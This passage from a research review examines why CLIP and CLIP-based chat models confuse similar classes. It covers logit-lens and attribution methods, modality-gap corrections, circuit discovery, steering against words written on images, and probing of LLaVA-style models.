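effect of a feature ≈ activation × (change in the cosine per unit of activation)

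The study compares this with its version of the logit lens, the fixed cosine between the feature's direction and the text embedding. If one ignores a small offset in the last normalisation, the estimated effect works out as

effect ≈ activation × size × [cos(feature, text) − cos(feature, image) × cos(image, text)]

where size is a positive factor that depends on the lengths of the vectors. The first term in the brackets is the logit lens score. The second is needed because a cosine ignores length, so a feature can lengthen the image embedding without turning it toward the text.

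In an invented example, a photo has a cosine of 0.27 with "crane", and two features each have a cosine of 0.20 with the same text, so the logit lens would rate them equally. But the first feature has a cosine of 0.3 with the image embedding, which gives 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.12, so it supports the label. The second has a cosine of 0.9 with the image embedding, which gives 0.20 − 0.9 × 0.27 = −0.04, so it slightly lowers the score.

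To test the estimates, Dreyer and colleagues switched off the ten highest-ranked features one by one in CLIP ViT-L/14, using 50 photos from each of 100 ImageNet classes. A better ranking makes the image's similarity to the class name fall faster, so the area under the similarity curve is smaller. In one version, the area was 16.8 for attribution patching, 20.0 for the logit lens and over 25 for a random order. Multiplying the logit lens score by the feature's activation did about as well as attribution patching here, but often did worse when the researchers started with all features off and added them back.

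The logit lens did best in one case, when the researchers ranked features by their average effect over random photos instead of photos of the class. Its scores don't depend on the photos, so an unsuitable sample can't distort them. The criticism therefore applies mainly to explanations of single images. It also applies to scoring features in the last layer, not to using the logit lens to read class scores from earlier layers.

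The correction term matters less for two similar classes, because subtracting one class's formula from the other's multiplies the correction by the difference between their image-text cosines. If the cosines for the two corgi breeds differ by 0.01, the correction is at most 0.01. The logit lens is then wrong mainly because it leaves out how active the feature is.

### Ambiguous names, written words and misleading cues

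Dreyer and colleagues then searched CLIP ViT-B/16 for features that support a class name unexpectedly. For each ImageNet class, they measured how much each feature normally contributes in photos of that class. They then looked at photos of other classes that scored almost as high for the name, and flagged features that contributed more than three standard deviations above the normal amount. A manual check left more than 220 failure cases:

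| Type of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Text written in the image | 21 |
| Other misleading cues | 57 |

These photos have a suspiciously high score for a wrong name, but CLIP may still have scored the right name higher. They come from a search for unusual features, so the counts don't show how common each type is among CLIP's errors.

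The researchers next measured how well CLIP separates real photos of a class from these misleading ones, using the probability that a random real photo scores higher than a random misleading one. Using ImageNet's longer class names instead of the short ones raised this probability by 13.5 percentage points for words with several meanings and by 6.0 points for compound nouns, but lowered it by 0.1 points for other misleading cues. Since only the text changed, the improvements correct readout errors. For images with written text, longer names and templates together added 11.7 points, perhaps because a single written word resembles a long prompt less than a short one.

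Linear classifiers trained on the same image embeddings handled ambiguous names and written text much better than the text embeddings did, but they handled the other misleading cues worse. A classifier trained on the photos can learn to rely on cues that aren't part of the class name, such as the graffiti on ImageNet's freight cars.

Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for skin images. The classifier learned to treat a red tint as a sign of harmless skin. When they made the images redder, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on the other images rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then trained a second classifier after adding random amounts of the "red" direction to the embeddings. In the same test, its accuracy on melanomas fell by only about 5 points. Both classifiers relied on the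 same encoder, so much of the first one's drop in accuracy on melanomas came from how it used the embedding.

These cases are not typical confusions between similar classes. "Pembroke Welsh corgi" has only one meaning, but its text embedding may still be imprecise if CLIP's training captions often had the wrong breed name or just "corgi".

### Can closing the modality gap correct the labels?

Given the modality gap, one might expect class names to work better after moving the image and text embeddings together. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, show why this can make accuracy worse. Let g be the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. The simplest correction subtracts αg from every image and adds αg to every text. At α = 0.5, the two averages coincide. Before the vectors are scaled back to length one, the new score is

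new score = image · text + α(image · g) − α(text · g) − α²(g · g)

For a given image, only the third term differs between classes, so the correction gives each class a bonus or penalty that is the same for every photo. In the earlier corgi example, Pembroke's cosine similarity was 0.01 higher than Cardigan's. If the correction gives Cardigan a bonus 0.015 larger than Pembroke's, the prediction changes to Cardigan.

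Sato and colleagues tested this with CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten image sets. A mild correction helped. At the best setting, it fixed 3,487 wrong predictions and made 1,556 right ones wrong. At the worst setting, it fixed only 5,238 and made 33,804 wrong. On average, 67% of the new errors in each set were predictions of just five classes, and the classes with the largest bonuses tended to be wrongly predicted most often. At α = 0.5, subtracting the bonuses again recovered part of the lost accuracy in most of the sets, which is good evidence that the bonuses cause many of these errors.

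The effect of correcting the gap depends on the method. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) subtracted one fixed vector along the main gap direction from the image embeddings of CLIP and SigLIP models, which again amounts to adding a fixed bonus to each class's score. This changed 27% of the predictions, but average accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7%, because 7.8% of the photos went from right to wrong and 5.8% went from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points when they subtracted the full average image embedding from the images and the full average text embedding from the texts, then rescaled the results.

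*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reports that closing the gap left accuracy unchanged and made predictions less sensitive to noise in the embeddings. The formula also allows for unchanged accuracy, because if g has the same dot product with every class name, all class scores shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The size of the gap alone is therefore weak evidence about whether it causes a particular mistake.

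The image-only shift in Sharma and Saxena's experiment leaves the difference between any two image embeddings unchanged, so more than a quarter of the labels can change without any change in what the embeddings encode about the photos. To check whether such a bias favours the Cardigan, a researcher could compare how often CLIP mistakes each breed for the other. If it labels many Pembrokes as Cardigans but almost never labels Cardigans as Pembrokes, shifting the threshold between the two scores may correct more errors than it causes.

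### Does the score for "tail" depend on a visible tail?

One way to separate similar classes would be to give CLIP descriptions of their parts. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether the score for a part shows that the part is visible. They compared photos of a class with and without a part that normally belongs to it, and added photos of a second class that lacks the part. The scores are average cosines multiplied by 100:

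| Image set | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class, part absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| ImageNet objects | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

The score depends strongly on the class but hardly at all on whether the part is visible. Photos without the part had the higher average score in 50% of the comparisons for birds, which is no better than chance, and in 40% for the other two sets.

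A description such as "a corgi with a long tail" may score high for either corgi breed, whatever the photo shows, because both breeds are corgis. Kazmierczak and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish whether the image encoder missed the tail. The image embedding may record that no tail is visible, while the text embedding of "tail" mostly points toward animals that have tails. To find out, we would also need to train a classifier on the same image embeddings to tell photos with a visible tail from photos without one.

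### Removing a layer from the text encoder

Changing the text encoder can also improve results when the fault seems to lie with the images. In *Reclaiming Lost Text Layers for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP to crop diseases, satellite photos, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Each task had five classes and one labelled image per class. Average accuracy rose from 55.9% with the full text encoder to 56.3% when they removed one middle layer, and to 56.7% when they instead kept the layer and added some of its output to the final text embedding. This suggests that the layer does contain useful information.

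The gains are small, and the researchers had to pick the best layer separately for each image set. Removing a badly chosen layer lowered the average to 50.7%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing the layer after seeing the results.

Zhang and colleagues kept the class names the same and changed the images. On ordinary ImageNet photos from 200 classes, removing a text layer never improved accuracy. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions, removing the seventh layer improved accuracy significantly. They conclude that the shift in the images prevents CLIP from using what that layer provides. So even if a change to the text side corrects an error, the error can still depend on how the image encoder represents an unfamiliar kind of image.

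## Does changing the suspected parts correct the error?

Switching off the right parts of CLIP stops most errors caused by words written on a photo and barely affects ordinary recognition. For confusions between similar classes, nobody yet seems to have corrected the label by finding and changing a faulty part. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) says in its introduction that its method corrects such confusions, but its experiments don't include an example.

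### Copying activations from one image to another

Activation patching tests whether a part of a network causes an error. It works best with two nearly identical images, one that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong. Suppose CLIP labels a Pembroke corgi "Cardigan" because a leash behind the dog looks like a tail. When a researcher edits the leash out of the photo, CLIP names the right breed. The test then has three steps:

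1. Run the model on the edited photo and save the output of every part.
2. Run the model on the original photo, but replace the output of one part, such as a head in layer 9, with the saved output. The later layers continue from there as usual.
3. Measure how far the margin moves toward its value for the edited photo.

share repaired = (margin after copying − margin of original) / (margin of edited photo − margin of original)

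Suppose the margin is −1.0 for the original photo and +1.0 for the edited one. If copying one head's output raises the original's margin to +0.2, the copy closes 1.2/2.0 = 60% of the difference and corrects the label.

A researcher can also copy a head's output in the other direction, from the original photo into the edited one, to see whether that head alone is enough to cause the error. The two tests can disagree if, for example, three heads each pass on the false tail and any one of them can cause the error. Repairing one head then won't correct the error, but copying one head's output into the edited photo will produce it.

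A repair can succeed even if the head wasn't faulty, since the head may have correctly passed on a mistake from an earlier layer. In the extreme case, copying the whole class token after the last layer always produces the edited photo's label, wherever the error arose. Repairs are more informative about the source of the error when the copied part is small.

Researchers can also set a part's output to zero or to its average, or subtract a particular direction from it, which is called steering. With any of these methods, a convincing repair corrects the errors without making the classifier less accurate on other images, and changing the same number of randomly chosen parts does not correct them.

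When the model confuses two similar breeds, the change must also be tested on images of the rival breed. Suppose switching off an attention head corrects 60 of 100 mislabelled Pembrokes but causes the model to label 55 Cardigans as Pembrokes when it had previously labelled them correctly. In that case, the change has mostly shifted the threshold between the two names, and the model is hardly better at telling the breeds apart.

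### Which connections does a class need?

Vi-CD, a method by Żukowska and colleagues, tests the connections between parts. A connection is the contribution that one attention head or MLP block makes through the residual stream to the input of one later block. Cutting it leaves the first part's effect on every other block intact.

For each class, the researchers took 128 photos that the model labelled correctly. They paired each photo with a copy in which software had removed the object and filled the gap, for example a corgi on a lawn and the same lawn without the corgi. They then went through the connections one at a time, replacing what each carried with its value for the empty scene. If the class score barely changed, they left the connection cut and continued with the reduced network. The connections that remain form the circuit for that class:

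input to a block = contributions from the photo (connections in the circuit) + contributions from the empty scene (all other connections)

To keep the search manageable, all heads in an attention block share one input, which divides the number of connections to test by roughly the number of heads per block.

In a supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD found circuits that kept almost all of the accuracy on their class with fewer than 10% of the connections. Faster methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. Vi-CD also clearly outperformed these methods in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32.

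These circuits describe how recognition succeeds, because all the photos had the right label. They also leave out evidence from the background, because it is the same in both versions of a photo. A circuit for "freight car" therefore couldn't explain why CLIP gave that label to an elephant on a railway track.

Żukowska and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either circuit. In CLIP, the circuits for the Pembroke and Cardigan corgis overlapped much more with each other than either did with the circuit for a revolver, which was most similar to the circuits for rifles. CLIP seems to recognise the two corgis largely through the same connections, so cutting a shared connection would probably lower the scores for both breeds.

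The connections that differ between the two corgi circuits are candidates for the cause of a confusion, but some of these differences may be accidental. When the researchers repeated the search for the same class with different photos, the overlap between circuits was only 0.6 to 0.8. For two circuits of equal size, that means they share 75% to 89% of their connections. A connection found for the Pembroke but not for the Cardigan might therefore also be missing from another Pembroke circuit built from different photos.

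About a third of the connections (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the searches for a class. Dog breeds also shared many of the connections that appeared in every search, so the similarity between their circuits isn't just noise. Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable. Using more photos made the circuits more consistent.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. If they are right, disabling one circuit may leave another that produces the same wrong label.

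### What Vi-CD shows about confused classes

According to its introduction, the paper demonstrates both a defence against written words and corrections of errors between easily confused classes, but the experiments include only the first. The other steering experiment uses a test that inserts words such as the names of weapons into image captions and measures how often the model matches a harmless photo with an altered caption.

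Steering the circuits for three kinds of gun reduced this rate from 11.7% to about 5%, with little effect on ordinary caption matching. Steering the same number of random connections reduced it to about 9%, so about 40% of the improvement didn't depend on choosing the right connections.

In the appendix, Żukowska and colleagues report two experiments on pairs of classes, drawn from ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, including a fish, a church and a parachute. In the first, they merged the circuits of two classes and found that the merged circuit could distinguish photos of the two without further training. In the second, they searched for a circuit directly, using an equal mix of correctly labelled photos from both classes. Most of its connections also appeared in the circuits of both single classes. They conclude that choosing between two classes uses the same pathways as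 recognising each.

The comparison makes such matches easy to find because a connection counted as belonging to a class if it appeared in any circuit found for that class over repeated searches. These circuits vary, so the combined set is larger than any single circuit.

Neither experiment starts from a wrong label or tests a way to correct one, and the two corgi breeds appear only in the measurements of overlap. The paper therefore shows that CLIP uses similar connections for similar classes, but it does not show that changing those connections corrects confusion between the classes.

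### Words written on a photo

If someone writes "goose" on a photo of a cat, CLIP may label the photo "goose" because of the word, even though nothing in it looks like a goose. This error is unusually easy to study because researchers can make two versions of a photo that differ only in whether the word is present.

Żukowska and colleagues used such pairs to find the connections through which a written word changes the label. For each part in these circuits, they calculated the average difference between its outputs with and without the text. They treated this difference as a text direction and removed it from the part's output:

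new output = output − strength × max(0, c) × text direction

Here c measures how much of the text direction the output contains. The maximum ensures that the method only removes text. The table shows the results for OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 before and after steering.

| Text on the photo | Photos labelled with the written word | Accuracy on photos with text | Accuracy on ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|---|
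| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose the steering strength that reduced the attack's success by about 90%, so the other two columns are more informative than the first. With one large word, steering restored about two-thirds of the accuracy lost on the photos with text. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell by only 1.2 percentage points. Removing words along the border lowered it much more.

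The averages cover 13 words that were already effective. In an initial test of large text, writing "orange" changed the label to "orange" in 56.5% of the photos, but writing "projectile" never changed it to "projectile".

The controls support the choice of connections. Steering the same number of randomly chosen connections reduced the attacks' success much less than steering the selected ones. Steering only connections outside the circuits didn't help until the model's general accuracy had fallen badly, and in some settings it made the attacks more successful.

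### Do the responsible parts lie early or late?

Hufe and colleagues used probes to trace written words through the layers. They also located attention heads that pass information about the words to the class token. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photos. For each head, they measured the share of the class token's attention to the patches that fell on the text. In ViT-B, the few heads where this share was exceptionally high were all in the second half of the network.

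One of these heads attended more to the patches when a photo contained text. It also did this for some photos that were supposed to be text-free but turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags, so it does not respond only to the artificial text in the experiment.

The Dyslexify defence works through a model's attention heads from highest-scoring to lowest. It switches off a head's contribution to the class token if this improves accuracy on photos with text. It stops before accuracy on ordinary photos falls by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row fail to help. It never switched off more than 10.1% of a model's heads. Accuracy on ImageNet photos with added text rose by up to 22 points across the models tested.

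Hufe and colleagues also changed the selected heads gradually instead of switching them off. Making the class token attend more to itself and less to the patches weakened the attacks, and the opposite change strengthened them. This is good evidence that these heads help cause the errors.

Liu and colleagues searched only the last fifth of the layers for heads that read text, without using class labels. Their method splits each head's output into sparse features. A head probably reads text if its features respond to photos that have little in common except writing, or if its activity depends mainly on the patches with text. They then made these heads ignore the patches.

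They compared the methods on five OpenCLIP models, using 180 photos of objects with words on sticky notes. Average accuracy rose from 45.6% to 63.7% with Dyslexify and to 82.4% with the better of their own two selections. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell by 0.3 points with Dyslexify and by 1.0 point with their selection. On another set of photos with notes, the two methods tied at 70.9%.

Much of the accuracy loss on ordinary photos comes from switching the heads off when the photos contain no text. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that switched a head off only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on text-free photos. For the largest model, this reduced the biggest accuracy loss on ordinary photos from 2.9 points to 0.4.

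These results may seem to conflict with Vi-CD's. Żukowska and colleagues found that steering only connections into early layers made the attacks much less successful. They conclude that identifiable pathways in the early part of the network carry the text.

Dyslexify changes only what attention heads add to the class token, while Vi-CD's steering changes the outputs at every token position, including the patches. A plausible explanation for why both work is that early layers combine strokes into letters and words in the patch tokens, and later heads carry the result to the class token, so interrupting either step would prevent the error.

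Correcting an error by changing early layers therefore doesn't show that the wrong label forms there. Disturbing the strokes of the letters might be enough to prevent the model from reading the word in later layers, just as blurring the photo would. Similarly, correcting the error in the last fifth of the network doesn't rule out a contribution from earlier layers.

### Switching off sparse features

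Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested which layer is best for removing misleading cues. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, selected features that were more active when a cue was present, and set these features to zero, one layer at a time.

In one test, CLIP classified celebrities' faces as male or female, with blond hair as the misleading cue. Accuracy for the worst-performing combination of gender and hair colour rose from 77.8% to 81.1% at layers 7 and 8 (the layers are numbered 0 to 11). In Waterbirds, where the background is the misleading cue, the largest gain in worst-group accuracy was only from 22.4% to 24.6%, at layer 2. When the researchers accepted losses of up to four percentage points in the other groups, the best results were 86.7% at layer 9 for the faces and 36.6% at layer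 5 for the birds.

Switching off random features instead had almost no effect. But the evidence that middle layers work best is weak. The accuracies for the worst group of faces change in steps of 0.56 points, which suggests that the group contains 180 photos. If so, the improvement from 77.8% to 81.1% is a difference of six photos, and layers 7 and 8 did better than the last layer by one photo. Joseph and colleagues also picked the best of several autoencoders for each layer.

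They suggest that cues spread over the whole picture, such as backgrounds, are easier to remove in early layers, before mixing with other features, and that local cues such as hair are easier to remove in later layers. This may be true, but Gandelsman and colleagues achieved a much larger gain on Waterbirds by changing late attention heads in a bigger model.

To reduce errors caused by written words, Joseph and colleagues changed only the last layer, switching off 495 of its 49,152 features. This raised accuracy on the three sets of photos with notes from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Changes to early connections, late heads or last-layer features can therefore all reduce this kind of error.

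Steering can also force an answer that has nothing to do with the image. Joseph and colleagues set single features to very high values and found some that made CLIP give a particular answer, such as "dragon", with near certainty. About 11% of the features they tested in the last layer had a strong and fairly specific effect on the output. So even if turning up a "Pembroke" feature changes the label to "Pembroke", a lack of that feature may not have caused the original mistake.

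### Can steering separate similar classes?

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, come closest to correcting confusions between similar classes. Their method, VS2, rewrites the last layer's class token as sparse features, amplifies all the active ones and adds the resulting change to the original token. It uses no class labels. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 61.1% to 64.5%, and some classes gained much more:

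| Class | Accuracy before | Accuracy with VS2 | Most common wrong label corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 55% | 80% | Lawn mower |
| Forest | 35% | 58% | Pine tree |
| Man | 53% | 74% | Boy |
| Snake | 61% | 76% | Worm |

Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that amplifying an image's distinctive features helps the right class overtake its nearest rival. Their own algebra points to a simpler possibility. Before it is scaled back to its original length, the new class token is

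new token = x + a(x − m) + a × reconstruction error

where x is the original class token, m is roughly the average class token of the training photos, and a is the overall steering strength. If we ignore the reconstruction error, this gives (1 + a)x − am, which points in the same direction as x − [a/(1 + a)]m. At the best setting for CIFAR-100, a is 1.05, so VS2 comes close to subtracting half of the average class token from every image.

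Subtracting a fixed vector raises or lowers each class's score by roughly the same amount for every image, as happens when researchers close the modality gap. VS2 may therefore correct "boy" to "man" by making "man" more likely for every photo. If so, it should also change some correct "boy" labels to "man". Chatzoudis and colleagues report losses in some classes, though these are smaller than the largest gains. Comparing VS2 with simply subtracting the average would show how much the sparse features add.

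The gains are smaller where most classes look alike. On photos of 200 bird species, VS2 raised accuracy from 51.8% to 52.7% in ViT-B/32, and two other CLIP models gained 1.1 and 1.8 points. On aircraft types, ViT-B/32 gained 2.8 points. These gains required an autoencoder trained on photos from the same set. With an autoencoder trained on a mix of three other sets, accuracy on aircraft fell from 24.9% to 18.6%.

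Using class labels to train the autoencoder didn't help much with the birds either. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained it to give photos of the same class similar features. This raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 64.5% to 70.6% on CIFAR-100, but only from 52.7% to 53.0% on the birds.

One reason may be that similar classes have nearly the same steering direction. The researchers calculated a direction for each CIFAR-100 class from typical photos. The average cosine between two classes' directions was 0.23, but it was 0.91 for beetle and cockroach and 0.89 for mouse and shrew. Moving an image one unit in the "beetle" direction therefore also moves it 0.91 units in the "cockroach" direction, so the margin between the two classes may barely change.

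Steering toward the right class works if the true class is already known. When Chatzoudis and colleagues used the direction for each photo's true class, accuracy on the birds reached 91.0%. This shows that the class token can be moved to the right label, but not that the model had detected the species, because the true label supplied the missing information.

The VS2 results also give little evidence about where the original errors arose. In ViT-B/16, steering only the last layer gave 68.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Steering the last two layers gave 65.7%, and steering the last three gave 59.4%, below the 64.0% without steering. These tests steered the earlier layers together with the last one, so the losses may come from changes that build up across layers. They don't show the effect of changing only the layer where two classes become confused.

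Other researchers target confused classes without first locating a cause in the encoder. *CAPT* (2026) trains CLIP's prompts on examples of classes that the model mixes up. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) changes human-readable concepts linked to confused classes, and most of the errors it corrected on a flower photo dataset involved the classes it had targeted. Such methods can reduce confusion between similar-looking classes, but correcting an error through training doesn't establish which part of the original network caused it.

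## Do the same errors appear in chat models built on a CLIP encoder?

Chat models that accept images also confuse similar classes. They are often worse at identifying dog breeds and bird species than a CLIP-style encoder alone, so many of these errors must arise after the encoder. CLIP itself has trouble with other details, such as which way a dog is facing, and researchers disagree about how much this explains the chat models' mistakes.

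*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the chat model InternVL3 on multiple-choice questions about birds. It was right 90.8% of the time when the options came from different genera, such as an albatross and a gull, but only 61.2% of the time when they were species of one genus, such as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross. Other chat models showed a similar drop, including LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder.

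### How a chat model uses the encoder

In LLaVA-1.5, CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into 576 patch tokens. A small two-layer network, called the connector, converts each token into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model takes these vectors and the question as input and generates the answer. It does not receive CLIP's class token, and LLaVA-1.5 does not use CLIP's text encoder. An error can therefore begin in the image encoder, the connector or the language model. Training leaves the image encoder unchanged, so researchers can compare LLaVA-1.5's answers with CLIP's.

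### Pictures that CLIP embeds alike

The argument that the encoder causes these errors rests largely on MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), a test that Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Eyes Wide Shut?* They searched two image collections for pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. For 150 such pairs, they wrote questions about a visible difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing scores 25% on average.

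People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 answered both questions correctly in 24.7% of the pairs, and only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing. Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine types and had CLIP match pictures to captions for each type. LLaVA-1.5 tended to fail on the same types as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7.

That correlation comes from only nine data points, and the two models could fail on the same type of question for different reasons. Also, two embeddings with a cosine of 0.95 are still 18° apart, whereas a difference of about 0.6° separated the two breeds in the first corgi example. CLIP may therefore encode the difference between two pictures even when their embeddings are this similar.

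When Tong and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the CLIP features in the original LLaVA with DINOv2 features, its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but it followed instructions less well. Combining CLIP and DINOv2 features in LLaVA-1.5 added only 3.3 points, or five pairs. With CLIP alone, LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for the original LLaVA with the same encoder and resolution, so changes to the later stages and their training helped at least as much as a different encoder.

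In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of errors on individual MMVP examples. They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 18 of the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-NeXT, four layers before the one that supplies the language model's patch tokens. In one picture, an elderly person stands with a walking frame, but the model answered "sitting". Features for wheelchairs and sitting were active in the encoder. When the researchers switched them off, the answer changed to "standing".

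In a second picture, someone wearing a glove holds a cup. The model answered that the cup was on a surface, even though features for gloves were active. It answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten". Lim and colleagues conclude that the encoder had detected the glove but the language model had not connected it with the word "hand".

These two cases suggest that even pairs chosen to expose CLIP's weaknesses can produce errors of both kinds. But each is a single example without a control. Switching off "sitting" features might also make the model answer "standing" for a person who is sitting, and the reworded question might lead the model to choose the more detailed option whatever the picture shows.

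### Better answers from the same encoder

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, examined whether CLIP's encoder lacks the details tested in MMVP. They turned the questions into captions and compared CLIP with chat models that use its encoder unchanged. CLIP matched 14.0% of the pairs correctly, compared with 36.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 50.0% for LLaMA-3-V. The encoder must retain some of the details that CLIP's own comparison misses, but it may lack others, since the best of these models failed on half of the pairs.

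The difference was much larger for left and right. On pairs such as a mug to the left or right of a plate, CLIP got 1.9% right and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%. To find out why, Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose language model received only CLIP's class token. It scored 8.7%, while a version trained the same way on the patch tokens scored 68.9%. So the language model can extract the direction from the patch tokens but apparently not from the class token.

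Training CLIP further on LLaVA's data, with its image encoder fixed, did not raise its score on these pairs. LLaVA-1.5 still did better than CLIP after the researchers converted it into a model that compares image and text embeddings, so its advantage does not depend on generating text.

### Where do dog breeds get lost?

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared three stages of several chat models. They trained linear probes on the average of the encoder's output tokens and on the average of the connector's output tokens, and they scored the written answers. The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5.

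| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe after connector | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.6% |
| Counting up to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

For dogs and birds, accuracy drops sharply between the connector and the answer. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from labelled photos of each class, while the language model had to know the names already. But zero-shot CLIP also has only the names, and it scored 84.0% on the dogs and 71.0% on the birds. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the cause is a shortage of training examples, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerns dog breeds. A larger language model raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on dogs from 31.0% to 49.4%, still far below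 the probes.

The probes' poor results on position don't support the paper's claim that the encoder causes these errors, because averaging the patch tokens discards their order. LLaVA-1.5 answered more accurately than the probe on the encoder, and a language model without the picture did no better than chance, so the extra information must have come from the encoder's tokens.

*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) makes a fairer comparison without probes. Each model chose between the correct name and the four wrong names that an OpenCLIP model rated most similar to the photo. Across ImageNet and datasets of flowers, pets and food, the chat model Molmo averaged 68.4%, while the CLIP model that supplies its encoder averaged 86.7%. The best chat model, Qwen2-VL, scored 4.6 points below its encoder.

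They also changed one part of LLaVA-1.5 at a time. A better language model raised the score on these classes by 7.5 points, and training the language model together with the connector in the first stage raised it by 5.5. When the connector had its usual preliminary training, a better encoder raised the score on these classes by 4.5 points, but the score on general questions about images by only 1.2. The encoder therefore limits recognition of similar classes, even though the chat models don't use all the information it provides.

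Results from specialised images also suggest that the errors arise in the language model. Yu and colleagues trained a probe on LLaVA's features for remote-sensing images and got 94.8% accuracy, while LLaVA answered 60.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Qwen2.5-VL showed the reverse on ordinary aircraft photos, with 94.8% for its answers and 62.1% for the probe. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of weak visual features. However, the model chose from a selection of names, while the probe had to choose among all the aircraft classes, so the two numbers measure different tasks.

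### Is the evidence there but unused?

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (October 2026) estimated in *Encoded but Unused* how many errors occur even though the model has encoded the evidence for the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in crowded photos. Only LLaVA-1.6 has a CLIP encoder.

The method applies the logit lens to the image tokens inside the language model. For a yellow car, it checks at every layer how often "yellow" ranks above other colours on the car's patches. A small classifier combines these scores to predict whether the model has encoded the colour, and a second classifier does the same for the car itself. Both classifiers found evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

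Such classifiers can be wrong, so the researchers calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and counted how often the classifiers then failed to find evidence:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors without evidence, original photo) / (share of errors without evidence, noisy photo)

For LLaVA, the classifiers find evidence missing in 15.6% of the errors, and the published bound implies that they recognise missing evidence about 69% of the time. If that rate is at least 69%, evidence is missing in at most 15.6/69, or about 22.5%, of the errors, so it is present in at least 77.5%. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%.

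The bound depends on that assumption, which could fail for objects with a typical colour. If the encoder passes on "banana" but not its colour, the language model's layers may still rank "yellow" highly because bananas are usually yellow. The classifiers would then detect evidence of colour that did not come from the picture. The noisy photos would not reveal this mistake, because noise hides the banana as well as its colour.

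When Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object's patches, they corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others. This difference is in the expected direction and gives some independent support, but about three-quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained uncorrected.

### Why copying activations changed nothing

*Encoded but Disconnected*, also from October 2026, reports that the right answer often appears inside the language model and then has no effect. The main test used yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The right answer ranked first in at least one middle layer in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 68.5% of InternVL3's.

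Much of this may reflect the bias toward "yes" mentioned earlier. According to *Encoded but Disconnected*, the middle layers favoured the right answer in at least 95% of the cases where a model wrongly said "no", but in under 5% of those where it wrongly said "yes". Middle layers that favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed would produce this pattern. Adding LLaVA's layer 12 scores to its final scores corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers, which fits the same explanation.

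The paper's other main result comes from activation patching. Copying a layer's activations from a question the model had answered correctly fixed none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most one of 50 in InternVL3. The paper concludes that the answer in the middle layers doesn't influence the output.

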